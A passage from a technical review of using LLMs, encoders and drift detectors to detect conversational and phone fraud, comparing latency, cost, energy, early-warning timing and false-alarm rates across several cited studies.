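Valdes Gonzalez provides much cleaner measurements. He trained three encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT) and ran each on a Google cloud server with two CPU cores and 2 GiB of memory. He timed each request from sending the text to receiving the label, so the encoders' times include the network too. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran on their providers' services. GPT-4o answered with one token and Claude with five. He ran every test three times, after ten warm-up requests.

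The table covers two tasks with two classes, positive and negative: single sentences from film reviews, and whole reviews. "Examples" means a few-shot prompt.

| Model | Sentences: p50 / p95 / p99, ms | Sentences: $ per million | Reviews: p50 / p95 / p99, ms | Reviews: $ per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 98 / 124 / 143 | 5.19 | 235 / 519 / 656 | 12.44 |
| RoBERTa | 133 / 207 / 249 | 7.07 | 622 / 1,467 / 1,699 | 32.98 |
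| BERT | 147 / 192 / 227 | 7.79 | 480 / 1,122 / 1,207 | 25.44 |
| GPT-4o | 377 / 591 / 1,057 | 192.48 | 345 / 546 / 901 | 842.78 |
| GPT-4o, examples | 326 / 519 / 1,095 | 387.48 | 395 / 635 / 1,239 | 1,537.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,394 / 2,048 / 2,755 | 326.67 | 1,313 / 1,869 / 2,568 | 1,174.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, examples | 1,109 / 1,895 / 2,457 | 599.67 | 1,315 / 1,952 / 2,510 | 2,120.01 |

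On the sentences, the encoders respond 2 to 14 times as fast as the LLMs at the median, and their 99th-percentile response times are shorter than every LLM's median. The LLMs also cost 25 to 116 times as much.

On the reviews, GPT-4o without examples was faster than BERT and RoBERTa, both at the median and among the slowest requests. Only DistilBERT was faster than GPT-4o. Encoders do more computation for longer texts, which takes noticeable time on two ordinary cores. GPT-4o runs on the provider's much more powerful hardware, so most of its response time was probably network and queueing delays, which don't depend on text length. Valdes Gonzalez says the encoders have one to two orders of magnitude lower cost and latency, but the table supports that only for cost.

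The long-text result matters for fraud detection because conversations are long. A typical SEConvo conversation has 11 messages of about 47 words each, or more than 500 words, while the reviews averaged 333 tokens for GPT-4o, including the instructions. A full-size encoder on a cheap server could therefore take longer than an LLM service to judge a whole conversation. A GPU would probably fix this, and a word-counting classifier hardly has the problem.

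The study's four tasks were sentiment and topic classification, not fraud detection, with between 25,000 and 560,000 labelled training examples. The accuracy results are therefore little guide to what a developer with 400 labelled conversations could expect. The latencies are more applicable, at least for judges that reply with only a label, because a computer takes about as long to process 300 words about a film as 300 words about a research contract.

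### Reasoning time and energy

Zschache and Hartwig, of the German Environment Agency, ran LLMs on GPUs at two universities, so there was no wait for a commercial provider. The models sorted 189 public comments on the choice of a nuclear waste site into 14 categories. The researchers trained the traditional classifiers on another 189 comments and gave the LLMs no examples.

| Model | Accuracy | Seconds for 189 texts | Seconds per text | Energy, watt-hours |
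|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, TF-IDF | 0.41 | 0.01 | under 0.001 | under 0.01 |
| Logistic regression, embeddings | 0.57 | 1.64 | 0.009 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 36.9 | 0.20 | 5.86 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.48 | 161.6 | 0.86 | 48.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B (reasoning) | 0.46 | 2,543 | 13.5 | 702 |

Logistic regression on embeddings was the most accurate of the 17 models tested and about a hundred times as fast as Llama 70B. But the accuracy ranking depends on the task. On each of four other datasets, with 200 training examples per dataset, at least one LLM beat the best traditional classifier.

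The extra time spent reasoning is probably more relevant to a fraud judge. The last two models in the table are the same size, but the one that reasons before answering took 16 times as long and wasn't more accurate. Reasoning didn't consistently help on the other datasets either. A verdict that takes 13 seconds would be too slow for a live warning. But reasoning may help more with judging a stranger's intent than with sorting comments, and newer models may reason more efficiently. A developer should test the same judge at low and high reasoning settings, and use the slower one only if it catches more frauds or raises fewer false alarms.

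Energy use rose almost exactly in proportion to run time. On the main computing system, a good approximation was:

energy in watt-hours = (0.1 + 0.09 × number of GPUs) × seconds

For Llama 70B on two GPUs, this gives 45 watt-hours, close to the measured 48.6. Someone who knows the run time on a given machine can therefore estimate the energy without a meter. The figures for the smallest classifiers are less reliable, because the software recorded power only every 15 seconds.

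Extra GPUs shortened response time but didn't save energy. Splitting Llama 70B between two machines nearly doubled both response time and energy use, because the two halves ran one after the other and had to communicate over the network.

Llama 70B used about 0.26 kilowatt-hours per thousand texts. That electricity would cost about four cents at an assumed price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the GPUs are likely to cost much more than the power.

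### The price of a verdict

Providers charge for input and output tokens separately:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

The 500-odd words of a typical SEConvo conversation come to nearly 700 tokens. The instructions, names and message numbers bring the input to about 900. A label, a confidence, a few message numbers and a short rationale take about 90 tokens of output. GPT-6 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens in the October 2026 revision, so a thousand conversations cost:

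900,000 × $2 / 1,000,000 + 90,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $1.80 + $0.90 = $2.70

This matches the figure Şenol and colleagues calculated from the token counts of their actual requests. The table gives their results for all ten LLMs used as first-pass judges without examples.

| Model | $ per million tokens, input / output | $ per 1,000 conversations | Macro-F1, 360 test conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
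| Llama 4 Scout | 0.08 / 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.777 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 / 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.812 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.14 / 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.820 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.747 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.24 / 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.802 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 0.33 / 2.75 | 0.54 | 0.758 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 / 10.00 | 2.70 | 0.814 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.32 / 3.96 | 4.10 | 0.791 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 3.30 / 16.50 | 6.49 | 0.828 |
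| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.00 / 12.00 | 6.62 | 0.802 |

The most expensive judge costs about 67 times as much as the cheapest, but price is a poor predictor of accuracy. Claude 5 Sonnet costs 40 times as much as GPT-6 Luna, but its macro-F1 is only 0.016 higher, which is well within sampling error. On these figures, a developer should try the cheap models first. Most of the prices come from the catalogue of Arizona State University's AI platform, which hosts Gemma and Llama 4 Scout itself, so a commercial provider may charge different prices for those two.

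A model with lower token prices can still cost more per verdict. DeepSeek V4 Pro has lower prices than GPT-6 Sol for both input and output, but its verdicts cost 50% more. If it also read about 900 tokens per conversation, input accounts for only $1.19 of its $4.10. The remaining $2.91 would pay for about 730 output tokens per conversation, eight times as many as the requested reply needs. The extra tokens are presumably internal reasoning, which providers usually bill as output. The reliable way to measure a judge's cost is to run a hundred conversations through it and check the bill.

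Examples in the prompt add to the input of every request. Including four SEConvo conversations of 700 tokens each would raise GPT-6 Sol's cost from $2.70 to about $8.30 per thousand conversations, unless the provider discounts repeated text. Having the LLM reread a conversation after every new message also multiplies the cost, while sending it only flagged conversations reduces the cost.

Prices are changing quickly enough to overturn published comparisons. Valdes Gonzalez used prices from January 2026, when GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and he thought moderate price cuts were unlikely to change his conclusions. GPT-6 Luna's prices in the October revision are 95% to 96% lower. At Luna's prices, the tokens GPT-4o used on the short sentences would cost $7.80 per million requests, while BERT cost $7.79. BERT's 25-to-1 cost advantage over judges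 that answer with a single label has therefore nearly disappeared. This assumes that Luna would need no more tokens than GPT-4o, but it may need more if it reasons before answering.

### What the price leaves out

The revision puts the cost of the ensemble at approximately zero, because it counts only payments for LLM services. A small classifier still needs a server. Valdes Gonzalez calculates an encoder's cost per request as

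cost = median latency × (processor cores × price per core-second + GiB of memory × price per GiB-second)

With two cores at $24 per million core-seconds and 2 GiB at $2.50 per million GiB-seconds, the server costs $53 per million seconds. At 0.147 seconds per sentence, BERT therefore costs $7.79 per million requests, as shown in the table. But this figure includes only the time when the server is working. At the same rates, a server that stays on all day costs $4.58, even if nobody uses it. GPT-6 Sol could judge about 1,700 conversations for that amount, and GPT-6 Luna about 29,000, so the LLM could be cheaper on a small site. Some cloud services shut down an idle server to save money, but the next request then has to wait for it to restart.

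Training takes little compute by comparison. Valdes Gonzalez's encoders performed best after a single pass through the training data. On one A100 GPU, that pass took BERT about three minutes for 47,000 sentences and nine minutes for 25,000 reviews.

Labelling a conversation by hand costs far more than having a language model judge it. If one person needs five minutes per conversation and earns $30 an hour, labelling 400 conversations costs $1,000. The same money would buy about 370,000 verdicts from GPT-6 Sol or six million from GPT-6 Luna. An LLM judge saves only part of the labelling expense, because testing it also requires labelled conversations.

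The largest omitted cost may be human review. Gemma 4 31B's precision and recall on SEConvo's 1,000 held-out conversations imply that it flagged about 41% of the benign ones, compared with about 19% for the ensemble. At those rates, Gemma would cause about 220 more reviews per thousand benign conversations. If each review took two minutes and cost $1, the extra reviews would cost about $220, while Gemma's own verdicts would cost 18 cents. The review time and cost are invented, and the false-alarm rates could be quite different on real conversations. But wherever people check flagged conversations, a small difference in false alarms can easily cost more than the LLM itself. Comparing detectors on token prices alone makes sense only if their false-alarm rates are similar or nobody reviews the results.

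### What fraud studies report

Very few studies of fraud detection publish the figures needed for such calculations. In the July 2026 survey, Gabani examined 18 sources on fraud detection and investigation and found none that reported clean latency or dollar cost per decision. One reported batch run times and one reported token counts. Of the 14 sources on content moderation, four had some evidence on latency, cost or efficiency.

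Gabani's criteria were strict but reasonable. Gabani counted latency only if a source gave the time per decision, the time for a streamed reply or an explicit limit the system had to meet. The total seconds in the 2025 SEConvo study would have counted as batch run time rather than latency. Gabani didn't accept token counts as dollar cost, although anyone who knows the price per token can convert them.

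The contrast with moderation is less certain than the absence of latency and cost figures for fraud. Gabani searched specifically for moderation systems in live use but did not search as specifically for fraud studies that report latency or cost, and acknowledges that this may explain part of the difference. One person also did all the coding, with no independent check. The collection ends in May 2026, before the SEConvo revision, which partly fills the gap by reporting dollar costs for ten LLMs.

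Gabani proposes a minimum checklist for anyone who wants to put an LLM into a live fraud system:

1. How quickly must the whole process produce a decision, and what share of cases will go to the LLM?
2. What does each LLM call cost at the expected volume, and is its added benefit worth the price?
3. Which outputs trigger an automatic action, which go to a person, and which lead to no automated action?
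4. Does evidence support the model's explanations, and can tests detect invented ones?
5. What happens when someone attacks the system, for example by hiding instructions in a message or planting false material in a database that the model consults?

The third question also covers calibration. Gabani adds that developers should separately report the effects on people, including reviewers' accuracy and workload. Gabani regards a system without most of this evidence as a prototype.

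## Judging a conversation before it ends

In the co-author offer, the soil chemist is at risk when the coordinator asks for his birth date, and again two messages later when she asks for his card details. A correct verdict on the finished transcript may help the platform block her account, but it comes too late to protect him. To warn him in time, a detector has to judge the conversation before it ends, with less evidence.

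### How often to ask for a verdict

A platform can have the model judge a conversation after every message, at fixed points such as the fourth and eighth messages, or only when a cheaper detector finds that the conversation has changed direction.

Judging after every message gives the earliest possible warning, but an LLM has to reread the conversation each time. If the conversation has T messages of equal length, the LLM reads one message for the first verdict, two for the second and so on:

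1 + 2 + … + T = T(T + 1) / 2

Judging a conversation of T messages after every message, rereading it from the start each time, takes (T + 1) / 2 times as much reading as judging it once at the end. For a typical SEConvo conversation of 11 messages, that is six times as much.

The cost grows even more, because the model must read the instructions and write a reply for every verdict. For the 700-token conversation priced earlier, with 200 tokens of instructions and a 90-token reply, eleven verdicts take 6,400 input tokens and 990 output tokens. At GPT-6 Sol's prices, a thousand conversations would cost $22.70 instead of $2.70, unless the provider discounts repeated text. Judging only after the stranger's messages would cut the input tokens by nearly half and lose little, since the chemist's replies contain no new requests from the stranger.

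Judging a conversation repeatedly also increases the chance of a false alarm. If each verdict on a benign conversation had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, eleven verdicts per conversation would produce at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20%, of them. Verdicts on overlapping text aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a test with one verdict per conversation can still badly underestimate how often a live system raises false alarms.

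Judging the conversation only at fixed points reduces both problems but can delay the warning. If the model gives verdicts after the fourth and eighth messages, it will not judge a request in the fifth until three messages later.

### The One-Class Drift Detector

Gözüaçık and Can designed the One-Class Drift Detector (OCDD) for long streams of data. In the October 2026 revision, Şenol and colleagues adapted it to conversations of about ten messages. The detector learns what a stranger's messages look like before any request for personal information and raises an alarm when later messages look different, so an alarm indicates a change in the messages, not necessarily fraud.

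1. An embedding model converts each message into a list of numbers, which a program reduces to ten.
2. The program collects a reference set of normal messages from the training conversations. These are the messages the initiator (the person who wrote first) sent before asking for personal information.
3. A one-class SVM learns a boundary around the normal messages, without needing examples of abnormal ones. It gives each new message an outlier score, which is higher for messages that fit the reference less well.
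4. The program also scores some normal messages that it kept out of training, and uses a high percentile of their scores as the threshold. At the 90th percentile, one normal message in ten counts as an outlier.
5. In a new conversation, the program scores each of the initiator's messages after the opening one. It raises an alarm when outliers make up a large enough share of the most recent messages.

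If o is 1 for an outlier and 0 for any other message, the alarm comes at the first message t for which

(o₍t−ℓ+1₎ + … + o₍t₎) / ℓ ≥ ρ

where the sum covers the last ℓ scored messages. The settings chosen on all 400 labelled conversations were ℓ = 2 and ρ = 0.5, so one outlier among the last two scored messages is enough. In the co-author offer, the message about the topic and deadline would probably look normal, while the request for a birth date would probably be an outlier and set off the alarm.

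False alarms are likely with these settings. The detector scores about five messages in an 11-message conversation. If each had an independent 10% chance of being an outlier, the detector would raise an alarm in 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of conversations in which nothing changed.

Şenol and colleagues tested the detector by cross-validation on the 400 conversations. They treated the first request for personal information as the start of the drift, which gave 316 conversations with a drift and 84 without. They counted a drift as located if the alarm came at that request or within the next two messages. The balanced score averages the share of drifts located and the share of drift-free conversations with no alarm.

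| Detector | Drifts located | False drifts | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCDD, reference of normal messages | 78% | 35% | 0.715 |
| OCDD, reference from the conversation itself | 87% | 99% | 0.443 |
| Alarm at the fourth message every time | 87% | 99% | 0.441 |

The fixed rule locates more drifts than the detector because 87% of the requests come at message 2 or 4. SEConvo numbers its messages from 0, so these are normally the initiator's second and third messages. The "fourth message" in the fixed rule is apparently message 4 in this numbering. But the rule also raises an alarm in nearly every conversation without a drift. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 0.5, which is a harder baseline than 0.441. The 95% confidence interval for the OCDD's score, 0.656 to 0.770, is above both.

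It is less certain whether its alarms come early enough. The median delay is two messages, and the two people normally take turns, so the chemist would typically have replied to the request for his birth date before the alarm. A warning could still stop him from sending his card details two messages later, if it appeared before he answered the request for them. The score counts such an alarm as a success even if the victim has already disclosed something.

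Late requests are harder to locate, and they are also the cases where a detector is most useful. In the 38 conversations where the first request came at message 6 or later, the detector located only 32% of the drifts, while the fixed rule located none.

The detector also needs more training conversations than the 40 in SEConvo's official training split. With settings chosen on those 40, its balanced score on the test set was only 0.486. Only seven of the 40 had no drift, so a false alarm in one of them changed the estimated false-drift rate by 14 percentage points. Somebody also has to mark the first request in each training conversation, not just label the conversation malicious or benign.

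### Why the conversation's own history is a poor reference

Şenol and colleagues also tested a detector that compares each message with earlier messages in the same conversation, which could allow for differences in people's styles. It did no better than the fixed rule.

The conversations are too short for the detector. In 69% of the fraudulent conversations that contain a request, the request comes no later than the initiator's second message. When that second message arrives, the detector has seen only one earlier message from the initiator, perhaps a greeting and a compliment about a paper. Almost any second message would differ from that, including an honest description of the project, so the detector raises an alarm at the first message it can score, whatever that message contains.

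Replacing TF-IDF with embeddings didn't improve the balanced score when the reference came from the conversation itself (0.443 with TF-IDF, 0.439 with embeddings). With the reference of normal messages, the score rose from 0.581 to 0.715. The conversation's own history might work better as a reference in a romance scam that lasts for months, where the detector would have hundreds of earlier messages to learn from.

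### Judging only the messages up to the alarm

Of the 316 conversations with a drift, 104 are benign, so an LLM judge has to decide whether an alarm indicates fraud. In live use, it has only the messages sent so far.

Şenol and colleagues simulated this with five inexpensive LLMs. Each judged the flagged conversations in full, then only up to the OCDD alarm, then only up to the fourth message. The alarm came an average of 6.8 messages before the end. The table gives the macro-F1 of the system's final decisions.

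| Judge | Whole conversation | Up to the alarm | Up to the fourth message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.872 | 0.870 | 0.872 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.852 | 0.825 | 0.822 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.842 | 0.852 | 0.862 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.837 | 0.805 | 0.802 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.842 | 0.774 | 0.767 |

Judging early changed macro-F1 by between −0.068 and +0.010, a small loss at most, and gave a warning almost seven messages sooner. Stopping at the fourth message worked about as well, so on this corpus a developer could skip the detector and judge every flagged conversation at that point.

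However, the test makes early judging look easier than it is. The ensemble flagged conversations using their full text, which a live system wouldn't have. Most of the conversations that reached the judges were therefore fraudulent, and a judge that called all of them fraudulent would have scored 0.874. A better test would give the ensemble the same shortened conversations as the judge.

Other studies measure how early a detector raises its alarm. In *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, a detector that used the conversation so far raised its alarm at turn 5.1 on average, compared with turn 8.2 for one that judged each message alone. On 83 real scam conversations, the full system's first alarm came at a median of turn 6 but a mean of 9.1, because some alarms came much later than the rest. These averages include only detected scams,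 so a detector that misses the difficult ones can appear faster than one that eventually finds them.

A fair comparison also has to hold the false-positive rate constant, because a detector can always warn earlier by warning more often. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this with 11,573 scam conversations reconstructed from reports to the US Better Business Bureau. After each turn, a model estimated whether the next turn would bring the final stage of the scam, such as a request for payment. The study set each model's threshold to give a false-positive rate of 10%, then counted the turns between the first alert and that final stage. Trained encoders predicted the final stage much better overall than LLMs given no examples.

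The data came from scam reports, so a false positive in this test is mainly an alert raised too early in a scam rather than one raised in an honest conversation. LLMs extracted the conversations from the victims' accounts, so the order and wording of the messages may differ from the originals.

Another option is to count turns from the first evidence of fraud, so that a detector isn't penalised for not flagging a conversation before there is anything to find. The detector in *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) was tested on customer-service conversations in which customers gradually revealed evidence of a scam. It usually identified the correct type of scam within one or two turns of the first evidence.

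### Recall against timeliness on the phone

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, had five LLMs judge Chinese phone calls after each speaker's turn. Some transcripts came from real calls on public video platforms. Others were synthetic, and the benign calls among them deliberately contained suspicious words. One prompt allowed only "fraud" or "safe", and another also allowed "uncertain". They compared the results with those from their earlier study, in which the models judged each call once, after it had ended.

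The table gives precision and recall on the synthetic calls.

| Model | Every turn, two labels | Every turn, with "uncertain" | Once, after the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 / 1.00 | 0.77 / 0.98 | 0.98 / 0.98 |
| GLM4 | 0.70 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 0.98 | 0.95 / 0.86 |
| Doubao | 0.94 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.94 |
| ERNIE 3.5 | 0.70 / 1.00 | 0.85 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 0.97 |

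When limited to two labels, the live judges caught nearly every scam but raised many false alarms. The published scores imply that about half the synthetic calls were scams, which would mean ERNIE flagged roughly 43% of the benign calls. Adding an "uncertain" label reduced this to about 17%, but ERNIE then missed 6% of the scams. The extra label hardly changed GPT-4o's precision.

Shen and colleagues attribute the false alarms to missing context. In one benign call, an airline agent helped a customer change a flight. When the agent mentioned paying the change fee at the 15th utterance, the two-label judge labelled the conversation fraudulent. With "uncertain" as a third label, the judge gave no verdict until the end, when it correctly labelled the conversation safe.

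Repeated judging probably contributed too. On the real calls, the models' recall was 0.98 to 1.00 when they judged every turn with two labels, but 0.72 to 0.96 when they judged the finished call. Missing context can't explain the higher recall during the call. If a single "fraud" verdict at any turn counts as a detection, as the examples suggest, each turn gives the model another chance to catch a scam or raise a false alarm.

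Letting the judge answer "uncertain" can delay the alarm. In one call from a fake police officer, the two-label judge raised the alarm at the sixth utterance, when the caller talked about credit card fraud and personal information. When the judge could also answer "uncertain", it raised the alarm at the tenth, when the caller asked for identity card details. The later alarm could still be in time, but only if it appeared before the victim answered. Shen and colleagues don't report the average delay, so it is unclear how typical this call is.

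### Live defence in rental conversations

In *Beyond Detection* (2026), Xu, Zafar and colleagues tested whether LLMs would intervene before a dangerous request. They wrote 300 conversations between a renter and a housing contact, 240 of them fraudulent. The contact eventually asked the renter to upload documents and pay an application fee. After each of the contact's five messages, the LLM chose whether to continue, verify, warn or stop. Any choice except "continue" counted as an intervention. In a second test, the LLM read the complete transcript and answered once.

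| Model | Scams: intervened live | Scams: intervened before the request | Benign: intervened live | Scams: intervened on full transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 20.8% | 31.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.7% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 55.4% | 20.0% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 96.3% | 1.7% | 72.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always intervened in time and rarely interrupted a benign conversation. Llama intervened more often in benign conversations than in fraudulent ones, so its warnings would do more harm than good.

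Whenever they intervened in a scam, all the models except Llama did so before the dangerous request. This is partly because the test also gave them public records, such as a staff directory and the official payment address, and the decisive evidence appeared before the request. A judge on a messaging platform seldom has a directory to check. Even with the records, GPT-4o intervened in only 15 of 60 cases where the contact really worked for the company but had no control over the flat in question, compared with 59 of 60 where only the payment or document channel was false.

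Four of the five models intervened in more scams live than on the full transcript, although the transcript contained more evidence. A likely reason, as with the phone calls, is that the models had more chances to intervene live. GPT-4o intervened in 20% of the 60 benign conversations live, but in none of them when it read each full transcript once. Xu and colleagues caution that the two tests also differ in other ways, such as the model seeing its own earlier answers in the live test.

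The good results for housing conversations didn't carry over to job searches. In a smaller test with 80 fraudulent and 20 legitimate job-search conversations, Claude intervened in 85% of the legitimate ones, compared with 1.7% for housing. GPT-4o intervened in 70% of them and GPT-4.1 mini in none, although GPT-4.1 mini again missed many scams. Twenty conversations give only a rough estimate, but the difference for Claude is too large to be due to chance.

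### Scoring speech directly

A phone system can also judge a call from its sound, without a transcript. Vo, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Warning Comes Too Late*, built a specialised classifier called StreamFraudNet that does this. It cuts the audio into two-second pieces and scores overlapping windows of five pieces each, so it gives its first score after 10 seconds and a new one every 2 seconds.

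For each window i, a pre-trained speech encoder and a small trained network produce a score yᵢ between 0 and 1. The score for the call so far is a weighted average:

score = Σ wᵢyᵢ, with wᵢ = e^(q·yᵢ) / Σ e^(q·yⱼ)

Training sets the number q. If q is positive, suspicious windows count for more than harmless ones, so a long stretch of small talk doesn't cancel out a brief demand for a bank number. Training requires only a label for each complete call.

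Vo and colleagues trained the system on 1,280 synthetic English calls and tested it on another 320. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen scam gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign call.

| Audio heard | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.953 | 0.865 |
| 20 seconds | 0.984 | 0.934 |
| 40 seconds | 0.990 | 0.947 |
| 60 seconds | 0.996 | 0.966 |

These results are impressive for so little audio, but the calls are probably easier to classify than real ones. A text-to-speech program read scripted dialogues, and in the example scam the caller claims to be from the Social Security Administration in the first sentence. Call length alone gave an AUC of 0.86 when the researchers combined three training runs, so the scam calls differ from the others in ways that have little to do with deception.

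After training on calls from a larger Mandarin benchmark, StreamFraudNet reached an accuracy of only 0.713 on that benchmark and missed 39% of the scams. A large audio-language model that reasons before answering had a published accuracy of 0.842 on the same benchmark. But StreamFraudNet is fast enough for live use. Even on an ordinary laptop processor, it processed audio more than twice as fast as the audio arrived.

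Its scores for individual windows suggest that it reacts mainly to certain words. In the example scam, windows about a suspended social security number scored close to 1, but a later window in which the caller threatened legal consequences and pressed for verification scored 0.004. In a harmless wrong-number call, the first window scored 0.71, apparently because the speakers exchanged phone numbers. The system would have warned that caller after 10 seconds with a threshold of 0.5, although the next window scored only 0.07. Requiring two suspicious windows in a row would have prevented this false alarm but would have taken two seconds longer.

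### Do warnings make people more suspicious?

Kim and colleagues tested how warnings affect people in the SCRIPTMIND study. Ninety Korean adults, in three groups of 30, listened to a simulated call from a fake prosecutor, knowing that it might be a scam. After each of five stages, they rated the caller from 1 (certainly an investigator) to 7 (certainly a scammer).

One group got no warning. A second got a single warning at stage 4, when the caller asked for financial information. The third got warnings throughout the call, each with a prediction of what the scammer would say next.

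| Stage | Repeated warnings | Single warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fake case | 5.63 | 5.40 | 5.07 |
| 2. Accusation | 5.60 | 4.77 | 4.80 |
| 3. Recorded interview | 4.63 | 3.87 | 4.13 |
| 4. Request for financial information | 6.27 | 6.00 | 5.23 |
| 5. Summons | 5.73 | 5.63 | 4.43 |

The groups differed significantly at stages 4 and 5 (p = 0.039 and 0.024). Kim and colleagues conclude that repeated warnings keep people suspicious, while a single warning has no lasting effect. The first claim is plausible, but the data don't support the second. At stage 5, after the single warning, the two warned groups were almost equally suspicious. Each differed from the unwarned group (p ≈ 0.02, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, without correction for multiple comparisons).

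Kim and colleagues found no significant effect of the single warning (p = 0.339) because they averaged suspicion over all five stages, including three that came before the warning. Repeated warnings may still help earlier in the call, since the group that received them was the most suspicious at stages 2 and 3, but groups of 30 are too small to be sure.

The two kinds of warning differed in content as well as number. The repeated warnings included predictions, and the researchers had selected predictions that turned out to be accurate. A live system would sometimes predict wrongly, which might make people trust the caller more.

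The experiment measured participants' suspicion, but not whether they would have hung up or kept their money. Every participant heard a scam, so it is unknown whether the same warnings would make people distrust a real prosecutor. Adding a genuine call with a few false warnings would test that, and whether people still take the next warning seriously.

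## Systematic errors of LLM judges and how to test for them

A systematic error repeatedly goes in the same direction or affects the same kind of conversation, so running the judge again does not remove it. The most serious one in the SEConvo results is over-flagging, where an LLM treats a legitimate request as fraud.

### Legitimate requests judged as fraud

In the October 2026 revision, Şenol and colleagues ran nine LLMs as second-pass judges on the human-labelled conversations. The ensemble had flagged each conversation and the drift detector had raised an alarm, so the LLM had to decide whether the drift was fraudulent or genuine. The last column averages the two success rates.

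| Judge | Fraudulent drifts recognised | Legitimate drifts recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 30% | 59% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 62% | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 20% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91% | 10% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99% | 0% | 49.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 93% | 5% | 49% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97% | 0% | 48.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 76% | 14% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 0% | 44.5% |

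A program that answered "fraudulent" every time would average 50%, and no judge did much better. Claude 5 Sonnet recognised more legitimate drifts than any other judge but missed 38% of the fraudulent ones.

The figures for legitimate drifts are rough. The ensemble had wrongly flagged only 27 benign conversations, and the percentages are consistent with about 20 of those containing a request. A judge that recognised none of 20 could still have a true recognition rate of up to about 15%. These conversations were also unusually hard, since the ensemble had misclassified every one, so the table probably overstates how often the judges would wrongly flag an ordinary request for an e-mail address.

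Şenol and colleagues suspect two causes: the LLMs' broad notion of "suspicious" and the second-pass prompt, which presents the drift as a fact. The revision partly tests the second explanation, because the same LLMs also judged the same 27 conversations with the first-pass prompt, which doesn't mention drift and defines proportionate requests as benign. Gemma 4 31B called 52% of the conversations benign on the first pass but only 11% on the second. Llama 4 Scout went from 52% to 15%. Six of the nine judges called fewer conversations benign on the second pass, but Claude 5 Sonnet's share rose from 33% to 59%.

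The prompt therefore seems to matter a great deal for some models, but it can't be the whole explanation. Even with the first-pass prompt, six of ten LLMs labelled most of the 27 conversations malicious, which is consistent with a broad notion of suspicion.

A better test would use all the SEConvo conversations that contain a request for personal information, 104 benign and 212 fraudulent. A developer could run them through four prompts, containing the statement about a drift, the definition of a proportionate request, both or neither. If removing the statement helps, the presupposition is at fault. If only the definition helps, the model's own idea of fraud is too broad. The test needs the fraudulent conversations because without them, a prompt that made the judge call everything genuine would seem to fix the problem. The 1,264 verdicts would cost about 20 cents with GPT-6 Luna.

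### Real scam messages

LLMs don't always over-flag. In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 175,430 scam exchanges from Reddit screenshots and took more than 230,000 benign conversations from Topical Chat, a public dataset of people chatting about set subjects. They asked four models whether each text looked like a scam.

The paper concludes that LLMs are overly sensitive to benign messages, but its figures support this for only one of the four models. Mistral Fraud, which was fine-tuned on synthetic fraud transcripts, flagged 60.2% of the benign conversations. LLaMA 3.3 flagged 0.5% of them and missed 6.9% of the scams. GPT-5 also raised relatively few false alarms, but it missed 18.8% of the scams. The low false-alarm rates are weak evidence of how the models would treat genuine workshop invitations, because the benign conversations were about topics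 such as films and sport, where people are unlikely to ask a stranger for a passport number.

All four models had the most trouble with scams that depend on a reply, such as romance scams and wrong-number scams. They easily recognised messages about parcels and road tolls, which follow fixed templates. A wrong-number scam opens with a casual message apparently meant for somebody else. If the screenshot ends there, it may contain no evidence of fraud, so a model that calls it harmless is marked wrong even though that is a reasonable reading of the text.

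A test should report recall separately for each type of scam, and for conversations with and without a request. A judge's overall recall can fall as the mix of scams changes, even if its recall on each type stays the same. In the Reddit data, reports of reply-based scams roughly doubled each year, while reports of link-based scams grew by 57%.

### False alarms when fraud is rare

The cost of over-flagging is easy to underestimate from a test set in which half the conversations are fraudulent, as in SEConvo's held-out set. Şenol and colleagues give precision P and recall R for that set, and the false-alarm rate f follows from them. With 500 frauds, a detector catches 500R and raises 500R/P flags in all. The remaining flags are false alarms, and dividing them by the 500 benign conversations gives

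f = R × (1 − P) / P

For the ensemble, f = 0.964 × 0.162 / 0.838 = 0.186. For Claude 5 Sonnet, it is 0.974 × 0.361 / 0.639 = 0.550.

Now suppose that a platform has 10,000 conversations, of which 1% are fraudulent. A detector catches 100 × R frauds and raises 9,900 × f false alarms, here rounded to the nearest 50:

| Detector | Frauds caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of flags that are frauds |
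|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 96 | 1,850 | 5.0% |
| SVM fitted without the test texts | 99 | 3,350 | 2.9% |
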